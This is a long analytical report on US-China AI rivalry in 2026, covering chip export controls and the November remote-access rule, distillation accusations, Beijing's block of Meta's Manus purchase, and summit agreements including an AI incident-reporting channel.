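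American controls also cover the machines that make chips. *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence* (Zheng, 2026) quotes Laila Khawaja of Gavekal Research, who thinks these controls have damaged China's ability to make chips cheaply and at scale. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium thinks advanced chipmaking is an engineering problem and that the Chinese state can do little more to speed up progress.

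### Models that keep up

DeepSeek took a real step towards independence when it adapted V4 to Huawei chips, because running a model for millions of users takes a lot of computing power. If Huawei's chips can do that work, an American ban cannot easily shut the service down.

But adapting a model to run on Huawei chips does not show that DeepSeek trained it on them. Training is harder on the hardware because thousands of chips have to work on the same model for weeks and constantly exchange results, so one slow or faulty chip can hold up the rest. Answering a user's question takes far fewer chips at a time, and a fault affects only some of the answers. A developer could therefore train on Nvidia's chips and serve its customers with Huawei's.

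Chinese models have come close to American ones. Just Security's seven-month figure for the gap is an average since 2023, so it does not show how large the gap was in 2026. Chinese state media claimed that year that the gap had "largely disappeared". Several of the experts Zheng consulted in July broadly agreed, citing benchmark results for Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Triolo told Zheng that China's leading open-weight models were cheaper to run and good enough for most tasks. The leading closed American models still had advantages in security and in serving large numbers of users.

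Z.AI says a new design lets GLM-5.4, which it built on a model with 750 billion parameters, perform as well as models with two to three trillion. If independent tests confirm this, the design would be a way to get more from scarce chips.

Good benchmark scores are weak evidence of self-reliance, however. The White House has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop K3, though the accusation is disputed. The Information also reported that Nvidia chips outside China had been decisive in K3's development, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). K3, one of the models that experts cited as proof that China had caught up, may therefore have depended on both an American model and American chips.

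### The reported $295 billion

Çıtak writes that China plans to spend $295 billion on AI over five years, with data centres across the country and domestic companies making up 80% of the suppliers. His headline about China launching the programme makes it sound more definite than it is, because his source is a Bloomberg report about the government's plans. He doesn't explain how much of the money would come from the state budget and how much from companies or banks, or whether the 80% refers to spending, equipment or the number of suppliers.

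Spread evenly, the money would come to $59 billion a year. Nvidia's customers worldwide spent almost twice that on its products in the three months to 25 October. This comparison could understate Chinese investment, because Alibaba, Tencent and other companies may also invest outside the programme. But the plan is not large enough for China to outspend the United States.

Chinese companies have other sources of money. Triolo writes that loans to small and medium-sized technology firms reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025, though only some of those firms work on AI. The chip designers Biren and Moore Threads have also sold shares to the public. Companies can spend this money on factories and engineers, but they cannot immediately buy the advanced machines that American controls keep out of China.

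China might make faster gains by using its existing chips better. Schaefer cites figures from a state-backed think tank that put cloud use at about 28% in China and 60% in the United States. Many Chinese organisations run their own small data centres, so they compete for the same scarce AI chips and use them less efficiently than a large cloud company would. The five-year plan calls for a national network that sends work to data centres with spare capacity, and for tighter control over where local governments build new ones.

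### Renting American chips abroad

Chinese developers also use Nvidia's best chips without importing them. A data centre in another country buys the chips legally, and the developer rents time on them over the internet. Export controls mainly cover the movement of goods, and these chips never enter China.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that would also have controlled some models' weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not replace it for another 18 months.

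Congress was already complaining about Chinese companies' overseas operations in the summer of 2026. On 31 May the Commerce Department issued guidance on a possible loophole allowing Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries to obtain Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200. At the July hearing, Representative Bill Huizenga asked Kessler why the guidance let those companies keep any chips they had obtained that way. Kessler replied that companies without a licence should report themselves. Huizenga called the answer unacceptable.

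### The rule of 19 November

The Trump administration responded to overseas renting with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using remote computing in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Unusually, the announcement credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the main provisions:

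- Anyone supplying advanced American chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know that it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.
- "Significant" means a total TPP above 12 million. Data centres that work together as one system count as one.
- The rule also applies if the chips' owner starts serving such customers later.
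- Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions".
- Most exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence too, with an exception for companies with American headquarters.

The threshold equals about 750 H100s or 330 B200s, according to KIberblick. DeepSeek reported training V3, its December 2024 model, on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. The run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or two months. A developer with 750 similar chips would need about five months for the same work. The rule therefore leaves room for research and training smaller models, but not for the much larger runs behind a frontier model in 2026.

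A developer could rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected data centres. This would work for running finished models or testing ideas, which can be divided into separate jobs. It would work poorly for training one very large model, and connecting the sites to share the work could make them count as a single site.

Enforcement depends on what the supplier knows. The Business Times mentions a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. In such an arrangement, a supplier might see only the operator's name. Washington can still threaten to cut off a data centre's future chips, and few operators could stay competitive without them.

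The market reacted within a week. The Business Times reported that Asian data centres were looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell 7% between the end of October and late November, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour. A small fall over a few weeks could have other causes, but we would expect one if Chinese customers were leaving.

China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November, before the rule took effect, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

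If Moonshot's reported forecast is right, losing all its overseas computing power would at least double the usual six months between its major releases. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, so K4 would arrive in mid-2027 or later instead of around January 2027. But the rule allows licences and smaller rentals, so Moonshot may not lose all its access.

### Do the controls slow China or make it independent?

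Khawaja considers the controls a partial success. They have held back Chinese chipmaking, but in July 2026 many chips were still reaching China through the grey market, and Chinese companies could rent others abroad. On this view, results so far may be weak because Washington left too many gaps, not because restrictions cannot work. Washington tightened the rules on rented chips in November, but it had spent the year approving H200 sales. According to Reuters' sources, it had also delayed adding the memory-chip maker ChangXin and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List.

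Moonshot's forecast supports Khawaja, because a company that could easily switch to Huawei's chips would not expect its next model to take twice as long. Trivium adds that Chinese AI laboratories earn about one-hundredth as much as their American rivals and that many lack enough chips to serve their customers. If so, the shortage costs them income they could have spent on research.

Triolo thinks the strategy has failed in many respects. Chinese developers kept pace by training on limited hardware, while American companies lost revenue that would have funded research and had trouble getting rare earths. The controls also gave Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, which gave Huawei income to improve its chips. This was part of Huang's case for selling to China.

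Restrictions can slow Chinese developers now and still help Chinese chipmakers over several years. It is harder to tell how much of China's progress the controls caused, because Beijing wanted its own advanced technology decades before Washington restricted AI chips and would probably have supported Huawei anyway. ByteDance and Tencent imported H200s when Beijing let them, which suggests that their demand for Huawei's chips depends partly on not being able to get Nvidia's. Beijing's import limits protect that demand as much as American controls do. Trivium calls the limits a mistake because they deprive model companies of chips, and Chinese chipmakers need those companies as customers.

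Better information about training would help settle the argument. If a Chinese company built a frontier model entirely on Chinese chips, and published how many it used and for how long, outsiders could compare those figures with the figures for a similar model trained on Nvidia chips. Huawei's production figures would show whether other companies could do the same. Independent tests would also have to confirm the model's quality on work beyond the usual benchmarks.

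The November rule offers another test, but its effects will be hard to separate from those of Anthropic's defences against distillation, which were tightened in the same months. Comparing companies would help. If developers that rented many chips abroad fall behind after February 2027, while similar companies that trained mainly in China keep to their schedules, the loss of computing power is the more likely cause. If Moonshot instead releases K4 on time after losing most of its overseas chips, and can show that it trained the model on Huawei chips, the case that controls hold China back will be much weaker.

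## Was the Manus block a response to Washington?

Beijing had probably decided to stop Meta's purchase of Manus well before the White House issued its distillation memorandum on 23 April 2026. The timing of the order, announced on 27 April, is much harder to explain. Officials gave no reasons, so analysts have had to infer the motive, and most of their accounts fit one of four explanations.

| Explanation | What we would expect to see if it were right |
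|---|---|
| Retaliation for the memorandum or other American measures | Beijing decides after the American move, links the two in public and hurts an American target |
| Leverage before the summit | Beijing offers to relax the order in exchange for something, and the case comes up in the talks |
| A warning to Chinese founders | Beijing publicises the order, puts pressure on similar companies and sees the reversal through, whatever happens with Washington |
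| Ordinary enforcement of Chinese law | Officials find a breach of an existing rule and treat similar companies the same way |

More than one could be true, because the reason for blocking the sale need not be the reason for choosing the date.

### How early Beijing objected

Soon after Meta announced the deal in December 2025, China's National Security Commission, which Xi leads, called it a "conspiratorial" attempt to hollow out China's technology base, according to OODA Loop's *Inside China’s probe of Meta’s ‘conspiratorial’ $2bn Manus deal*, which summarises a Financial Times report. The newspaper's two sources learned of this later, so the account is second-hand. But it was published before the April order, when nobody yet had a reason to play down a link with the memorandum.

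In January, Commerce Ministry officials were examining whether Manus had needed an export licence to move its staff and technology to Singapore and then sell the company, according to GigaLaw's *China Reviewing Meta's $2 Billion Acquisition of AI Startup Manus*. By March the NDRC was also involved, questioning Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao about possible violations of foreign investment rules, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). The NDRC banned the sale in April under the same area of law, so it was already pursuing that legal route about a month before the memorandum. Before the order came, some Chinese investors were discussing how to unwind the deal, according to The Decoder's *Beijing brands Meta's Manus acquisition as "conspiratorial"*.

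A decision like this needs agreement between several agencies. China's antitrust regulator joined the NDRC and the Commerce Ministry in the wider inquiry. The National Security Commission's reports usually go directly to senior Communist Party leaders. NDRC officials are therefore unlikely to have reversed a $2 billion American purchase 16 days before Trump landed without approval from that level, though no published document shows who gave it.

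The memorandum came out in Washington on a Thursday, which was Thursday night or Friday in Beijing, and the NDRC announced its order the following Monday. Chinese officials had one full working day in between, which is far too short for a review involving several agencies but long enough to release a finished order.

### Retaliation

Analysts have more often treated the order as part of the general rivalry over AI than as a reply to the memorandum. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia came close to calling it retaliation, saying in an Associated Press report carried by Newsday that the ban "mirrors U.S. export controls, entity lists, and investment curbs on China". The law firm O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) calls the timing "hardly accidental", but it is referring to the intensifying competition between the two countries and does not mention distillation.

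Other American actions that spring could also have provoked Beijing. Shengyu Wang, in Asia Society's *China 5*, points out that the order followed American sanctions on Hengli Petrochemical's refinery in Dalian over its purchases of Iranian oil. The House committee's vote on distillation and the State Department's cable also came in the week before the order. When two governments act against each other this often, almost any Chinese decision will come within a few days of an American one, so the four-day gap is weak evidence that one caused the other.

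Beijing often announces when it is responding to Washington. *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Beijing openly promised "necessary measures" in November 2026 after the new American limits on AI chips. Beijing did not link the Manus block to American actions in this way. This is only weak evidence against retaliation, because the NDRC was acting under national security rules, and saying it was retaliating against the United States would have undermined its legal case.

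Meta was also an odd target for retaliation, since OpenAI and Anthropic had led the complaints about distillation. Meta lost a growing business and the work it had put into combining the companies, but it reportedly got its $2 billion back. A government that wanted revenge could have imposed a harsher penalty.

### Leverage before the summit

*China, Meta, Manus, and the new shape of high-tech geopolitics* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, asks whether Beijing timed the order to show that it had leverage. The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* reports that observers saw the order as both a warning and a bargaining chip. TikTok was a precedent, having become a subject of trade between the two governments, according to the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore.

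China does seem to have been building leverage that month. *China Bulletin* (2026), written by staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes two new sets of regulations. The first, issued on 7 April, lets Chinese authorities investigate and punish foreign companies they consider harmful to the country's supply chains. The second, issued on 13 April, allows action against companies that comply with American sanctions. According to a report carried by Inside Retail, an anonymous American official told Reuters that Beijing was using the first announcement to test how badly the White House wanted to keep the trade truce.

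Those regulations suit bargaining better than the Manus order does, because Beijing can offer not to use them. An industry source described the regulations to Reuters as "almost like loading the gun without actually firing it". Beijing had already issued the Manus order, and by 28 April Meta was reportedly preparing to comply (Trivium China, 2026), so Beijing had less to offer Trump two weeks later.

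The block would probably also have been a weak bargaining chip, because Trump was unlikely to concede much to save the deal. Geopolitechs' *China's Quasi-Official Readout on the Manus Case* argues that Washington was uneasy about the deal too, and some Republican senators had condemned Benchmark's earlier investment in Manus.

Deccan Chronicle's *Manus AI To Resume 'Independent' Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2B Deal* (2026) reports that the separation went ahead after the summit. Beijing may have tried and failed to trade away the order, but nothing in the outcome suggests it.

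### What American officials said, and whether Trump raised it

The White House objected to the order without calling it retaliation. On the day of the announcement, White House spokesman Kush Desai promised to defend the American technology sector "against undue foreign interference of any sort". He did not mention distillation in the words Newsday quotes. Geopolitechs was wrong to write that the White House had issued no statement, but it fairly described the American response as muted.

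The congressional commission's staff also read the order as an effort to keep AI innovations in China and a signal to Chinese companies. They were willing to describe other Chinese actions that month as responses to America, and in the same bulletin they linked Chinese naval drills near the Philippines to military exercises the United States was holding with its allies. The staff do not speak for the commission, but their interpretation carries some weight because they follow Chinese policy closely and had reason to look for retaliation.

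American officials may have had another reason not to accuse Beijing of retaliating over Manus. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the administration seemed to want to avoid escalating in public before the summit. He was discussing the supply-chain regulations, but the same caution could have applied to Manus.

No public account shows that Trump raised Manus with Xi. Before the trip, senior American officials listed AI, boards of trade and investment, and the Iran war among the expected topics (Talcott, 2026, *Trump trip to China to focus on Iran, AI, and trade*). After the first day of talks, Semafor compared the two governments' statements and found that only the American one mentioned Chinese investment in the United States, the Strait of Hormuz and Iran's nuclear programme, while only the Chinese one warned about Taiwan.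 Semafor's comparison did not mention Manus, and neither did any of the six specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*.

CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* found the discussion of AI and chips "surprisingly muted", which makes a long exchange about one startup less likely. But official statements leave a lot out, and aides could have discussed the case separately.

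The planned Board of Investment was another possible route for the case. Geopolitechs' *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS* raised that possibility on the day of the order. In the DigiChina collection, however, Cory Combs of Trivium describes the board mainly as a way to decide which Chinese investments the United States should accept, and he counts AI among the obviously sensitive fields. As an American purchase of a company with Chinese roots, the Manus deal would have been a poor fit for the board.

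### A warning to founders

Of the Chinese sources who gave a motive, the closest to the government was Zhou Mi, a researcher at an academy under the Commerce Ministry. Zhou told state television that if Beijing allowed such sales, more companies might put their commercial interests ahead of national development and security. According to a summary by Delfineo (2026), people close to the case had similarly told the Financial Times that the order might mainly be a deterrent.

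Analysts outside China reached a similar conclusion. In The Edge Singapore's *Xi tests China’s reach by blocking already-done Meta deal*, Laila Khawaja called the order "a stark warning" to startups thinking of leaving. Kendra Schaefer wrote in Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* that Beijing "was never going to let that slide". She said her firm had predicted in January, three months before the memorandum, that Beijing would intervene.

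This explanation fits Beijing's treatment of other companies. By late April officials had reportedly told Moonshot and StepFun to refuse American capital without approval, and the commission's staff add that Beijing had ordered another AI company, MiroMind, not to relocate. Beijing had also punished Chinese technology companies before without American provocation. It stopped the financial company Ant Group from listing its shares in 2020, and made the ride-hailing company Didi leave the New York Stock Exchange after it listed there in 2021. In *Xi Is Right to Close the Pandora’s Box Manus Opened*, Ren (2026) defends the order while comparing its abruptness to that of the Ant decision.

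The decision to publish also makes sense as a warning. Chinese regulators usually settle such cases quietly, because companies consult them early and drop or change deals that look too risky. If Beijing had wanted only to recover Manus, it could have kept pressing Manus's founders and investors in private. Other founders noticed the announcement at once, according to Semafor's *China tech startups feel chilling effect after Beijing blocks Manus sale* (2026).

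Khawaja thought the order "largely symbolic" because Manus and Meta had already exchanged the money and technology. She was right that Meta could keep what it had learned, but the buyback by Tencent and other early investors returned the company largely to Chinese ownership. A Huxiu writer speculates, without offering evidence, that the NDRC may have demanded Chinese buyers and forbidden any one company to take control. These investors were natural buyers anyway because they already knew the business.

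### Ordinary enforcement

Chinese state media presented the order as normal regulation. Shen Ziying, a lawyer who specialises in foreign investment reviews, told an account affiliated with the state broadcaster that the companies were required to file for review and clearly had not. The NDRC has not confirmed this, but if it is true, officials had an ordinary breach to act on. Xu Shan, of a government-backed research academy, argued that the sale would have moved Manus's core technology and team abroad, which is what the review is meant to examine.

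Beijing probably had a real legal case against the sale, but it seems to have decided on the result first and then chosen the law that best allowed it. The National Security Commission had reportedly condemned the sale before any agency finished examining it. The Commerce Ministry then looked at export licences and the NDRC at foreign investment, though agencies may reasonably try several laws on a complicated deal. O'Melveny explains that the security review gave officials wide discretion and let them act fast, whereas an antitrust ban would have needed evidence of harm to competition and a published, reasoned decision.

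We also cannot yet tell whether Beijing treats similar companies alike. The commission's staff name three other companies with Chinese roots that followed a similar strategy: HeyGen, which moved to Los Angeles, and Tabcut and Wiz.ai, which moved to Singapore. Beijing has not publicly ordered any of them to undo a sale, but the staff do not report that an American technology group bought any of them outright. A better test will come when another startup like Manus is sold abroad, especially if the buyer is not American.

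### The likeliest explanation

The evidence best supports the view that Beijing acted to keep Manus's technology and team in Chinese hands and to discourage other founders from following it. Chinese law gave Beijing the power to do this, and there may have been a real violation to punish. The memorandum almost certainly did not start the process, though it could have affected the day of the announcement. Gaining leverage for the summit may have been a secondary motive, but there is little evidence for this beyond the date. The summit may also have made Beijing more willing to act, because if it believed that Trump badly wanted to preserve the truce, it could move against an American company without expecting much retaliation.

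In a broader sense, the order was still a response to American policy, even if nobody in Beijing was thinking about distillation. American investment rules gave Manus a reason to leave China, and its departure and sale alarmed Beijing. The buyer's nationality also mattered, since Chinese critics complained that the technology had gone to their country's main rival.

Several records could settle what remains uncertain:

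- The National Security Commission's original opinion would show whether it wanted the sale reversed from the beginning and whether it mentioned American restrictions.
- The NDRC's file would show when the review opened and when leaders approved the ban. If they approved it before 23 April, the memorandum cannot have caused it. If they had been ready to accept the sale with conditions and changed their minds that weekend, the case for retaliation would be strong.
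- Xiao, Ji and Meta's lawyers could say what officials told them in March and April, and whether anyone offered terms.
- Both governments' notes from the summit, and from the talks in Paris that prepared the investment board, would show whether anyone raised Manus and what Beijing asked for.

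## What did the summit settle about AI, and did the settlement last?

On AI, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing only that their governments should talk. They made no progress on the disputes over distillation, chips and investment. The trade truce was still holding at the end of November 2026, and the presidents had met twice more by then, but both governments had kept adding technology restrictions.

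### What each government reported

Each government published a summary of the first day's talks. Neither had published one for the second day when experts at the Council on Foreign Relations discussed the summit with journalists, so the experts had to rely on interviews with American officials and Trump's remarks. China's Commerce Ministry then issued a statement on 16 May, and the White House issued a fact sheet on 17 May.

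The American column in this table combines the White House's first-day account, as reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), with the fact sheet. Fortune (2026) and *The Xi-Trump Summit* (Huld, 2026) both compared the fact sheet with the Chinese statements.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Farm goods | China will buy at least $17 billion worth a year through 2028 | the two countries will expand farm trade; no figure |
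| Tariffs | no mention | both countries will cut tariffs on some products |
| Rare earths | China will address American concerns about shortages | China is reviewing export applications that comply with its rules |
| Taiwan | no direct mention | the most important issue between the two countries |
| Strait of Hormuz | both sides agreed that it must stay open | the presidents discussed "the Middle East situation" |
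| AI | no mention | no mention in the readout; a dialogue announced on 19 May |

The American and Chinese accounts of the summit rarely contradict each other. Each government mostly published what it wanted its own public to hear, so the Americans gave sales figures and the Chinese stressed that both countries would make concessions. But the gaps make it harder to judge later whether either side broke a promise. For example, Washington cannot easily hold Beijing to $17 billion of purchases if Beijing never confirmed the number.

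After the summit, officials from both countries addressed a question it had left open about the tariffs that the Supreme Court had struck down. On 19 May Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Reuters he believed China would accept the old rates "as long as they don't go higher". China's Commerce Ministry said the next day that it hoped the United States would keep tariffs at or below the level agreed in Busan. These statements removed the most obvious threat to the truce. The presidents did not extend the truce, however, and Bessent said he was "not in a rush" to do so.

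### "Constructive strategic stability"

Xi announced a name for the relationship, "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) lists its four parts: cooperation as the mainstay, competition "within proper limits", manageable differences, and lasting peace. Xi intended it to guide relations for "the next three years and beyond", which roughly covers the rest of Trump's term.

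In nuclear policy, strategic stability usually means that neither side has a reason to strike first, but Beijing seems to have meant something wider. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) notes that Foreign Minister Wang Yi used the phrase without mentioning nuclear arms control, although Trump said he and Xi had discussed denuclearisation. Junmin Wang, a sociologist who contributed to the DigiChina collection, traces part of the wording to Washington, which had adopted "strategic stability" in February 2026. Daily Sabah's *US reaction subdued after China lauds 'new positioning' in ties* (2026) reports that the American response to Xi's version was nonetheless muted.

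The definition seems hard to apply to AI because nobody said what the "proper limits" of competition were. Beijing could argue that chip controls exceed them, and Washington could argue the same about fraudulent Claude accounts.

The two governments also agreed to create two permanent bodies. The Board of Trade covers goods that raise no security concerns, and its first task was to negotiate tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports on each side. The Board of Investment is for discussing investment problems. Wang thought such bodies could make "surprise attacks" less likely, even if they did not create trust.

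Cory Combs of Trivium expected the investment board to matter more for technology because Bessent would chair it. Bessent had promised that investments in non-sensitive fields would not go to CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. Combs thought this would give the Treasury more say over what counted as sensitive, for instance in batteries. Neither board was an obvious place to settle a complaint about distillation.

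The boards were slow to start. The White House said in September that the Board of Trade had begun operating, but China's Commerce Ministry said the board first met on 13 November, by video.

### What the presidents said about AI in May

Trump brought some of the people with the most at stake. Caixin's *U.S., China Forge ‘Constructive Strategic Stability’ in Beijing Summit* (2026) names Elon Musk of Tesla, Tim Cook of Apple, Jane Fraser of Citigroup and Jensen Huang of Nvidia among the executives who met Xi. Trump asked each of them to introduce themselves, and Xi assured them of wider access to the Chinese market. Huang joined the delegation late, in Alaska, on the way to Beijing. His presence led people to expect news about Nvidia's H200 chip, whose sale Washington had approved but Beijing was holding up.

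The summit produced no settlement on AI. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the two sides had not discussed controls on chip exports. According to CSIS, Trump indicated to reporters on Air Force One afterwards that the talks on AI had covered little beyond working together on shared safety standards. He did not explain what the standards would require or who would write them.

Interest in safety had grown shortly before the summit, partly because of Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities that the company had released only to a limited group. In the DigiChina collection, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes that Chinese officials first dismissed Mythos as American hype or an excuse to restrict China's access, but then began to worry that American companies could build such tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese telephone networks and infrastructure exposed.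 This worry gave Beijing a practical reason to want both rules on misuse and a way to communicate in a crisis. Paul Triolo suggested going further and letting China share in using such models for defence.

On 19 May Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) gives no date, agenda or list of participants. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, described Guo as confirming earlier remarks by Bessent, a member of Trump's cabinet, so the claim did not come only from China. But the White House was slow to put the dialogue in writing, and CSIS found no similar American statement at the time.

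No public account of the talks shows that either president raised distillation. The official readouts do not mention it, and CSIS lists it among the AI problems still unresolved after the summit. The State Department had prepared a separate message to Beijing about it in April, so diplomats may have delivered the complaint without involving the presidents. If Trump raised it privately, he did not get a Chinese commitment that he thought worth announcing.

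### The companies Washington did not put on the Entity List

Washington also chose, both before and after the summit, not to blacklist a group of Chinese companies that officials had judged risks to national security. In 2025 a committee of American agencies approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker ChangXin and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List. The administration then held off because it was wary of raising tensions with Beijing, Stan (2026) reported on 17 June in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, citing a Reuters investigation.

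This delay is stronger evidence of deliberate restraint than a long review would be. A listing normally follows once the committee has agreed, so the delay came from a political choice, not officials' doubts about the cases. But the committee acted before Kratsios issued his memorandum on distillation, and the case against DeepSeek that Stan describes concerned the company's alleged support for China's military and intelligence operations, which a senior State Department official had described to Reuters. Listing DeepSeek would have punished that alleged conduct, even if it also served as a warning about copying.

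One argument for holding back is that a mass listing shortly before Trump's visit would have given Beijing a reason to leave American manufacturers short of rare earths again, as it had shown in 2025 that it could. Triolo calls escalating to force a settlement a "dead end". He argues that each new control invites retaliation, which spreads the damage to private companies and allies, and that the United States cannot quickly end its dependence on Chinese rare earths. On this argument, Washington gave up a limited penalty and kept supplies that American chip and aerospace companies needed.

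The administration's critics can point to a pattern. In December 2025 it had also paused plans for sanctions over Salt Typhoon, a series of break-ins at American telecommunications companies that may have exposed nearly every American's phone data to hackers linked to Beijing. Officials had feared that sanctions would hurt the new trade deal. CSIS thought that by May Washington had still not responded proportionately. When reporters then asked Trump whether he had raised cyberattacks with Xi, he said he had, that Xi had talked about American attacks, and that "what they do, we do too". Treating the two countries' hacking as equivalent will make it harder for Trump to justify sanctions over Chinese hacking later.

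Restraint can also lose its value if the other side gives nothing in return. No published account shows that Beijing offered anything specific in exchange for the delayed listings. The calm also did not stop the alleged copying. Anthropic dated most of Alibaba's campaign to May, June and July, during and just after the summit. Alibaba may have started before the leaders met, but if Anthropic's count is right, the company did not think the new goodwill was worth protecting.

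Events in the autumn weaken the argument that Washington had to hold back. The Treasury proposed a ban on American investment in Chinese AI companies in October, and the Commerce Department restricted their access to rented chips in November, but Xi still received Trump warmly. The administration may have overestimated how badly Beijing would react to a listing. However, the two measures came after the leaders had extended the truce, and neither publicly named over 100 companies as security threats, as a listing would have. Holding back was easier to defend in May, before the two governments had any working channel on AI, than by November.

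### The "Super Intelligence Dialogue"

The talks had no date for two months after Guo's announcement. On 21 July, Reuters reported that they would take place in September, before Xi's visit to Washington. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) called them the first AI dialogue between the two governments since Trump returned to office. Bessent was to lead the American side, according to Quartz (2026), which cited Reuters' five anonymous sources.

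Asia Times (2026) put intellectual property and the risks of frontier models at the top of the expected agenda. It reported that Chinese commentators attributed Washington's interest in talks to fear that China was gaining the upper hand, especially after Beijing formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July. Few of these commentators expected talks to stop new American restrictions.

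The two teams discussed AI before Xi arrived, during trade consultations on the weekend of 19 and 20 September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report from the state news agency, describes the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive". In diplomatic language, "candid" often signals disagreement. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), Bessent focused on creating a channel for reporting AI incidents.

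Xi and Trump seemed to disagree about AI safeguards when they met on 24 September. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) contrasted Xi, who urged them, with Trump, who resisted them. Two days before the meeting, Trump had told the United Nations that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control AI. Hours before seeing Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that the Justice Department was America's guardrail.

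In China's account of the 90-minute meeting, by contrast, Trump told Xi that the two countries should "maintain dialogue and strengthen cooperation on AI". The White House had published no account of its own by the next morning (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*), so nobody could check the wording against an American version. The two statements are compatible if Trump was happy to talk about AI but did not want the talks to lead to new rules.

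Both governments announced the results at the end of the visit. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which nearly match:

- The White House said the countries had established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and that the next exchange would take place "by November 2026".
- China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said the next exchange would take place "in November 2026".
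- Both announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

The White House also claimed that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers, but the Chinese text still calls it AI. The disagreement is trivial, but it shows that either side's account of an agreement is weak evidence of what the other accepted.

Neither text mentions distillation or intellectual property in its passage on AI, despite the earlier expectations. The agreement to exchange views on "risks and benefits" is broad enough for Washington to raise a complaint about copying, as it had done publicly two weeks earlier, but it does not oblige China to answer.

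CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs from the three-day visit, but analysts it cited thought the working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. The governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces and extended the truce to 10 January 2027.

### A hotline without instructions

Some people compared the incident channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The leaders of nuclear powers then wanted a quick way to explain an accident before the other side mistook it for an attack. An AI system that breaks into a foreign network could cause similar confusion, because the victim might not know whether a government, a criminal or a malfunctioning agent was responsible.

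The comparison makes the channel look better than it is, though. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

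Those details determine whether a channel like this is useful. A private company will usually learn of a problem with its model before its government does, so officials can pass on a warning only if the company tells them promptly. Officials also need to trust that the other side won't use the information to find a weakness in the model or to blame them for the damage. Without that trust, they have a strong reason to treat every incident as too minor to report.

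### Did the dialogue meet its November deadline?

China was publicly enthusiastic about the dialogue, as The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reported two days after the announcement. But on 8 October, when a Bloomberg reporter asked when the first meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning suggested asking the department responsible. Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* records the exchange.

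Bessent said more in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He said the presidents' coming meeting in Shenzhen would "advance" the dialogue, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of them, and he hoped the talks would "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

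A week later the talks were still only expected. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI. Bessent described the results the next day, but his remarks quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) do not mention a separate session of the dialogue. There is no public confirmation that officials held one before the end of the month.

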